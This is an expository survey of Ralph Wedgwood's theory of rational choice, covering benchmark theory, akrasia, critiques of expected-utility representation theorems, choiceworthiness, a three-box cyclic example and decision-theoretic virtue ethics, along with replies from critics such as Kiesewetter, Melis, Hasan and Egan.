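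A closer parallel to the button would be a belief that is evidence against itself without making itself false. Suppose your family history makes it 95% likely that you lack a certain gene, but carriers nearly always become convinced that they lack it, while other people rarely do. Becoming convinced does seem irrational, but there is an explanation that a defender of CDT can accept. Once you notice your conviction, it is part of your evidence, and your ordinary credence that you lack the gene should fall. Similarly, someone about to press the button should become more confident that she is a psychopath.

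Wedgwood's refinement of the argument suggests a further difference between belief and choice. He says that you could aim for credences that match the probabilities on the assumption that you adopt those credences. This tests whether your credences support themselves, much as ratifiability tests whether a choice does. A middling credence about the gene might pass, but the button case has no middling option, and both pressing and refraining fail. The analogy with belief gives some support to testing each option on the assumption that you choose it, but it doesn't justify benchmark theory's further step of ranking the options by scores that rest on different assumptions.

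### Weakness of will, means and ends

Wedgwood believes his formula easily explains why *akrasia*, or weakness of will, is irrational. An akratic person intends to do one thing while believing that another would be better. Kiesewetter objects that the explanation covers only people who are rationally certain that the alternative is better. Most weak-willed people are less sure. A smoker who is fairly confident that she shouldn't light another cigarette, but lights it anyway, seems akratic too.

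Wedgwood gives part of an answer in an earlier paper, *Akrasia and Uncertainty* (2013), where he criticizes John Broome's principle that, roughly, rationality requires you to intend whatever you believe you ought to do. Suppose you are very confident that you ought to do A. If you are right, A is only slightly better than B, but if you are wrong, A will destroy the world. You can then rationally intend B. You can even rationally choose something you are certain you ought not to do. In a case like Frank Jackson's example of three drugs, one of two options is best and the other is disastrous, but you don't know which. A third option is certainly second-best but not too bad, and you can rationally choose it. Wedgwood concludes that acting against your belief about what you ought to do is bound to be irrational only if you are certain of the full story.

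With the shortfall measure, the book's formula gives the same verdicts and also covers ordinary weakness of will. Suppose you are 90% confident that A is better than B, and the difference is 10 either way. Intending B then has an expected shortfall of 9, compared with 1 for A, so intending B is irrational even though you are not certain that A is better. But if the difference is 1 when A is better and 1,000 when B is better, the expected shortfall is 0.9 for B and 100 for A, and you should intend B.

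Kiesewetter's other kind of case, in which the belief is irrational, is harder. Suppose your evidence favours A, but you have talked yourself into thinking that B is better, and then you do A out of weakness of will. P can't just reproduce your credences, or the formula would never count a coherent set of them as irrational. If P follows your evidence, doing A counts as more rational than acting on your own judgement. This result is awkward for a theory on which rationality is coherence among a person's mental states, though some people will welcome it.

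Kiesewetter also points out that Wedgwood doesn't discuss incoherence between means and ends. Suppose Ana intends to fly to Lisbon and knows that she must buy a ticket, but does not intend to buy one. The requirement of feasibility suggests why this is irrational. As things stand, she almost certainly won't fly, so her intention to fly is almost certainly incorrect, and she would do better to plan on buying a ticket or give up the trip. The shortfall measure doesn't capture this, because it compares only the values of options that the person would carry out, a restriction Wedgwood placed on benchmark theory in 2011. A full account would have to weigh the failure to carry out an intention against the choice of a worse option.

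### Evidence, guidance and "ought"

Melis doubts that a single notion of rationality is enough, because being coherent and responding well to evidence may conflict. In one of his examples, from James Pryor, you have good evidence for a credence of 0.8 in a proposition p. You are also confident that another proposition, q, is logically equivalent either to p or to its negation, but you can't tell which. Your credence in q should be either 0.8 or 0.2, so you settle on the midpoint, 0.5. This seems reasonable, but it makes your credences incoherent.

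A similar case raises a problem for choice. Suppose q is in fact equivalent to the negation of p, and someone offers you a $4 ticket that pays $10 if q is true. At a credence of 0.5 the ticket is worth $5 to you, so it seems reasonable to buy it. But conceptual truths have probability 1 under P, so P presumably gives q a probability of 0.2, which makes the ticket worth only $2. Wedgwood allows for thinkers' limits by comparing them only with ways of thinking available to them. That might excuse your credence, since you can't work out a better one, but it less clearly excuses buying the ticket, because you could easily have declined it.

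Melis also asks why coherence should be good for the demon's victim, whose coherent beliefs are mostly false. Wedgwood's answer requires worlds with demons to have a low probability under P. He admitted to Melis in correspondence that he had not yet explained why they do, but insisted that an explanation exists. The missing explanation also matters for choice, since P determines the expected incorrectness of whatever the victim decides to do.

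Hasan questions Wedgwood's account of guidance. Wedgwood thinks that your mental states guide you if it is no accident that you think as rationality requires, and that a suitable general disposition is enough for this. Hasan imagines a person called Truepref, whose disposition to form precise beliefs about his own preferences is highly reliable but artificial. His beliefs are not true by accident, but from his own perspective they might as well be. If these beliefs are not rational, it is hard to see how choices that rely on them could be, even when those choices minimize expected incorrectness. Hasan treats such cases as a challenge for the later volumes, not a decisive objection.

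Kiesewetter is puzzled about the sense in which we ought to be rational. Early in the book, Wedgwood says that this "ought" is relative to the person's information. He later connects it with the value of rationality itself, and Kiesewetter argues that this makes it an objective "ought", which does not depend on what the person knows. In chapter 9, Kiesewetter finds a second "ought", by which we ought to minimize expected incorrectness from our own perspective. The same choice should satisfy both in any particular case, because Wedgwood defines the most rational choice as the one with the least expected incorrectness.

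Conflicts between values are a more practical problem. Wedgwood recognizes many kinds of value, each with its own "oughts", and Kiesewetter asks which of them should settle what we do. The formula for expected incorrectness doesn't settle this, because we need to know how good the options are before we can apply it. The figures of −90 and +10 in the button case already depend on some way of weighing your own life against a world without psychopaths. Wedgwood's *Published Articles*, a list that runs to 2026, contains no reply to the reviews, but it includes a recent paper called "Dilemmas as Conflicts Between Values".

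## 2017 to 2026: what a rational choice maximizes

All the rules discussed so far start from numbers for how good each option would be in each state. Many decision theorists derive these numbers from the chooser's own preferences. On this view, which Wedgwood calls neo-Humean, a rational choice maximizes expected *utility*, where utility measures how strongly the chooser prefers some prospects to others. In *Must Rational Intentions Maximize Utility?*, Wedgwood argues that a rational choice instead maximizes the expectation of a kind of objective goodness. In 2003 he questioned whether preferences have any authority over what we should do. In this paper he argues that preferences, as neo-Humeans must understand them, can't be measured in the way the neo-Humean theory needs.

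### What a representation theorem proves

Suppose Ana prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. This ranks the fruits but doesn't show how far apart they are for her. We can use gambles to measure the distances. If she is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of an apple and a 0.3 chance of a cherry, we can set the utility of the apple at 1, the cherry at 0 and the banana at 0.7.

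A *representation theorem* makes this method general. It shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

Some of the axioms require coherence. If Ana prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If she prefers A to B whether or not it rains, she must also prefer "A if it rains, otherwise C" to "B if it rains, otherwise C". And if she would rather win the better of two prizes if it rains than if it doesn't, she must also prefer to bet on rain for any other pair of prizes.

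The *structure axioms* concern the range of prospects she ranks. In the standard versions, this range must include every mixture of its prospects, every mixture of those mixtures, and so on without end. The axioms also require her to rank every pair, so a rational person would need infinitely many preferences. Wedgwood objects that each preference takes up some of a finite mind's resources, and that rationality can't require the impossible. He also cites the philosopher James Joyce's point that someone may reasonably have no preference between goods too different to compare.

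Joyce and others reply that a rational person needs only preferences that *could* be extended coherently to the whole range. There are usually many such extensions, each with its own utility function. On this view, she prefers A to B if A has more utility on every function, and she may choose any option that comes top on at least one. Other theorists treat the strength of a preference as a psychological fact that could exist even if no theorem proved it. But neither group can give up the coherence axioms, because anyone whose preferences maximize expected utility satisfies them. Wedgwood therefore asks what preferences would have to be for rational people to satisfy these axioms.

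### Liking, choosing and judging better

If preferring one thing to another means liking it more, a rational person's preferences may not form a consistent ranking. You can like a person's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, and these mixed feelings are not irrational. Utility theorists could appeal instead to what you desire all things considered. Wedgwood answers that such a desire would have to come from reasoning, which would make it more like a choice or a judgement.

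Preferring could instead mean choosing. People sometimes pick arbitrarily between options they regard as equally good, so Wedgwood suggests looking at which options they consider eligible before they pick. His main objection to this interpretation uses an example from John Broome. You can choose a career in the army (A) or the church (B). Neither is better, and both are eligible. Now add A+, the same army career with $500 more in salary. A+ is clearly better than A but not clearly better than B, so A and B were not exactly equal, or any improvement to A would have made it better than B. With all three available, A+ and B are eligible and A is not. If preferring means choosing, you now prefer B to A, though you had no preference before. Wedgwood concludes that no fixed set of utilities can represent both situations.

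A utility theorist can answer with the method of several utility functions. Suppose that two functions fit your preferences.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Army (A) | 10 | 5 |
| Army with $500 more (A+) | 11 | 6 |
| Church (B) | 5 | 10 |

If only A and B are available, each comes top on one utility function, so you may choose either. If A+ is available too, A never comes top, and you may choose A+ or B. These are Wedgwood's verdicts, and they require no change in any utility. A is ruled out because A+ is better than A, so we need not say that B is also better than A. The example is a problem only if we infer a preference from which options are eligible in a larger set. A utility theorist could instead define a preference between two options by what you would choose if only those two were available. Wedgwood might object that this is a mere disposition, and that the requirements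 of rationality apply to actual states of mind. But he accepts conditional choices as actual states of mind, and a person could make a conditional choice about each pair she considers.

He considers a different reply that treats "A when only B is available" and "A when A+ is available too" as different prospects. He argues that this would undermine the representation theorem, which needs the same outcomes to appear in many different gambles. He also points out that you can desire one thing more strongly than another, but it's hard to see what choosing it more strongly would mean.

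The last possibility is that to prefer A is to judge it better, but it is unclear how confident you must be. Suppose your credence is 0.51 that A is better by 1, and 0.49 that B is better by 100. You think A is more likely to be better, but B's expected value is higher by 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49, so you should choose B. If preferring A means thinking it more likely to be better, then a rational person will sometimes choose against her preference.

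We could avoid this by saying that you prefer whichever option you expect to be better on average. Such preferences would satisfy all the coherence axioms, as long as your credences are coherent. But Wedgwood argues that your expectations of goodness would then guide the choice, making preference and utility redundant.

However, this doesn't show that rational choices fail to maximize utility. If preferences follow expected goodness, rational choices maximize both utility and expected goodness, and the dispute is about which explains the other. A neo-Humean could point to someone who doubts that anything is objectively better than anything else. This person still seems able to choose sensibly between carrying an umbrella and getting wet, and her preferences would explain how. Daniel Hausman describes preferences as total comparative evaluations, which she might still be able to make. Wedgwood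 replies that Hausman never makes clear how these differ from judgements of value.

Another way to defend utility is to say that people have whatever preferences make the best sense of their behaviour. Wedgwood accepts that this may be useful for predicting what people do, but he thinks that "rational" evaluates their real states of mind. His hardest problem is explaining where the numbers for goodness come from. Neo-Humeans can construct utilities from preferences, but he needs some other way to establish that one option is better than another by 100 rather than by 10.

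### Choiceworthiness

In Wedgwood's account, a rational choice maximizes the expected value of a kind of goodness he calls *choiceworthiness*. This can't be an ordinary good such as money or pleasure. For any such good, it seems permissible to take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble's expected value is 100.5 units. If taking the 100 units maximizes expected choiceworthiness, and getting nothing has zero choiceworthiness, then getting 201 units must be at most twice as choiceworthy as getting 100. Wedgwood concludes that choiceworthiness must be "tailor-made" for the theory of rational choice.

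This could make the theory empty. If Ana can measure choiceworthiness only by first working out which gambles it is rational to take, the measure can't help her decide whether to take one. She needs an independent way to judge choiceworthiness. For example, she might think that going from nothing to 100 units matters more than going from 100 to 201, and conclude that she should take the 100. Wedgwood seems to have something like this in mind, since he says that a rational chooser is guided by her credences about how good the options are.

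But suppose Ana thinks that every unit matters equally, and still wants to play it safe. Calling her irrational is hard to reconcile with Wedgwood's claim that caution is permissible for any ordinary good. If she is rational, choiceworthiness must differ from goodness as she judges it, and she still has no way to measure choiceworthiness. Wedgwood acknowledges that a complete account of choiceworthiness would need much more work.

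Wedgwood concludes from the two careers that choiceworthiness sometimes gives only a partial ranking, in which two options are not equal but neither is better. This could help with gambles too. If the safe 100 and the gamble are both permissible, and would remain so if the prize rose from 201 to 202, they can't be exactly equal in expected choiceworthiness.

Wedgwood also concludes that an option's choiceworthiness depends on which other options are available. B is no more choiceworthy than A when those are the only options, but becomes more choiceworthy than A once A+ is added. In a note, he links this to his solution of Newcomb's problem, benchmark theory, which scores each option relative to its alternatives. One-boxing scores −500 only because two-boxing is possible.

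### Three boxes

Many decision theorists accept the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third. If you would choose the church over the army, learning that you could also become a dentist shouldn't make you choose the army. In his 2011 paper, Wedgwood gives a case to show that benchmark theory must violate this principle. You may take one of three boxes, whose contents depend on the state of nature.

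| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 |

State 2 is 90% likely if you choose A or B, and state 1 is 90% likely if you choose C. If only A and B are available, the benchmarks are $1,000 in state 1 and $450 in state 2, so A scores 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = +305 and B scores −305. The table shows the result for each pair.

| Boxes available | Scores | Rational choice |
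|---|---|---|
| A and B | A +305, B −305 | A |
| B and C | B −710, C −810 | B |
| C and A | C +45, A −405 | C |

Whichever box the theory recommends when all three are available, another box beats it when only those two are available. EDT and CDT avoid such cycles if the probabilities stay the same, because they score each option without reference to the others.

Wedgwood does not work out which of the three boxes to take. His rule against dominated options excludes A, since C pays the same in state 1 and twice as much in state 2, and B then beats C. So adding C changes the recommendation from A to B, even though you shouldn't take C. Without that rule, A would rank first with a score of about −67, although C is never worse than A.

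Wedgwood sees nothing wrong with such changes. Nobody can be in a situation where only A and B are available and, at the same time, in one where C is also available. A chooser needs to rank her options only for the situation she is in, and on Gandalf's principle, what matters is how those options compare with one another. He accepts a different principle, that someone reasoning about only some of the options in a situation should rank them the same way as someone reasoning about all of them. Benchmark theory satisfies this principle because the benchmarks are the same for everyone reasoning about that situation.

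This position is consistent, but people can face different situations one after another. If each exchange were evidence about the states in the way the original choices were, someone with box A might pay to exchange it for C, then pay to exchange C for B, and then pay to exchange B for A. She would end up with box A again and less money. Wedgwood's reply is about situations that nobody can be in at once, and it doesn't deal with such a sequence.

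The example of the two careers doesn't support this kind of dependence either. Adding A+ rules out A, but it never requires you to choose B when you would otherwise have had to choose A. Adding box C does reverse a required choice. A theorist could therefore accept everything Wedgwood says about the careers and still reject his verdicts on the boxes.

### Numbers for values that conflict

Partial rankings also create a problem for benchmark theory. In 2011, Wedgwood assumed that each option has a definite degree of goodness in each state, from which the theory subtracts a benchmark. But if the army and the church are incommensurable, no single pair of numbers represents their goodness, so there is no midpoint to use as the benchmark.

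A possible answer comes from his work on ethics. Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, judges acts by virtues such as justice, beneficence and prudence. (The paper was a conference draft, and a version came out in 2025 in a volume on the philosopher Joseph Raz.) We can judge whether the gap in justice between two acts is large or small, and Wedgwood takes this to suggest that we can measure degrees of justice on a scale with meaningful intervals. This would give him numbers without deriving them from preferences. He then measures how far an act falls short on each virtue, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and averages the total using probabilities conditional on the act. If αᵢ is the weight of virtue i, and Vᵢ(A, w) is the shortfall of act A on that virtue in world w, the formula is:

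- Expected overall vice of A: the sum, over all virtues i and worlds w, of αᵢ × Vᵢ(A, w) × P(w | A)

Different people may reasonably use different weights, within limits. Wedgwood illustrates this with a case from Seth Lazar. A woman can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill and using his body as a shield, and she is 90% sure that Bill ordered the attack. If he didn't, killing him has an injustice of 10, so its expected vice is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Letting herself die has an imprudence of 10. On these weights she has most reason to kill Bill. A saintly person might give justice more weight and prudence less, making the scores 9 for killing him and 8 for dying. Killing him is still not morally wrong given her evidence, because it is the best option on at least one reasonable weighting.

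The same method could provide the numbers that benchmark theory needs. We could calculate the benchmarks separately for each reasonable weighting, and permit any option that scores highest under at least one weighting. Wedgwood does not propose this combination, and it would weaken his case that choiceworthiness depends on the available options, because fixed values under each weighting already give the right verdicts about the careers.

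Egan (2023), in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, “Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics”*, suspects that the dispute between EDT and CDT returns here. How virtuous an act would be can depend on background conditions that the act merely indicates, so Egan thinks the formula may invite the complaint about managing the news that Wedgwood himself made about EDT.

In Newcomb's problem, the rational choice depends on the benchmark from which we measure shortfalls. Suppose that prudence is the only relevant virtue and we measure shortfalls in money. If we measure from the best outcome in any world, $1,001,000, one-boxing falls short by about $1,000 and two-boxing by about $1,000,000, so you should take one box. If we measure from the best option in each state, one-boxing falls short by $1,000 and two-boxing by nothing, so you should take both. Wedgwood says only that acts that are optimal with respect to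 a virtue have no vice in that respect, which does not clearly settle which benchmark to use. Measuring within each state would preserve his verdict that you should take both boxes, but it would bring back the regret benchmark he rejected in 2011.

Egan also points out that some values may not fit a system of weights. A judge may be more eloquent when announcing guilty verdicts, but no amount of eloquence should count against justice. He asks whether Wedgwood would treat rationality as he treats moral wrongness, so that a choice is irrational only if it loses on every reasonable weighting. That would suit the careers example, where both choices seem rational.

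### Finding options, and the missing book

*The Predicament of Choice* (Wedgwood 2017) starts from the fact that people can't choose an option they haven't thought of. They can be irrational by deciding too quickly or by looking for more options when they already have enough. Wedgwood proposes that a rational person is sensitive to whether searching further has a higher expected value than deciding now. This sensitivity has to be unconscious, so all rational decisions depend partly on mental dispositions that operate without our awareness. Benchmark theory makes the decision to stop searching more important, because a new option can change which of the old ones it is rational to choose.

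There is no public sign that Wedgwood is close to publishing *The Rationality of Choice*, the missing third volume. His September 2024 CV lists six papers in progress and no book. USC Dornsife's *Online Papers* page (2023), updated in April 2026, lists seven unfinished papers and no book. His publications since 2017 include a handbook chapter, "Practical and Theoretical Rationality" (2021), but no full theory of choice.

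One of the unfinished papers is called "A General Account of the Measurement of Value". Wedgwood has lectured on measuring value since January 2017. A successful account could supply the numbers that both choiceworthiness and benchmark theory need.
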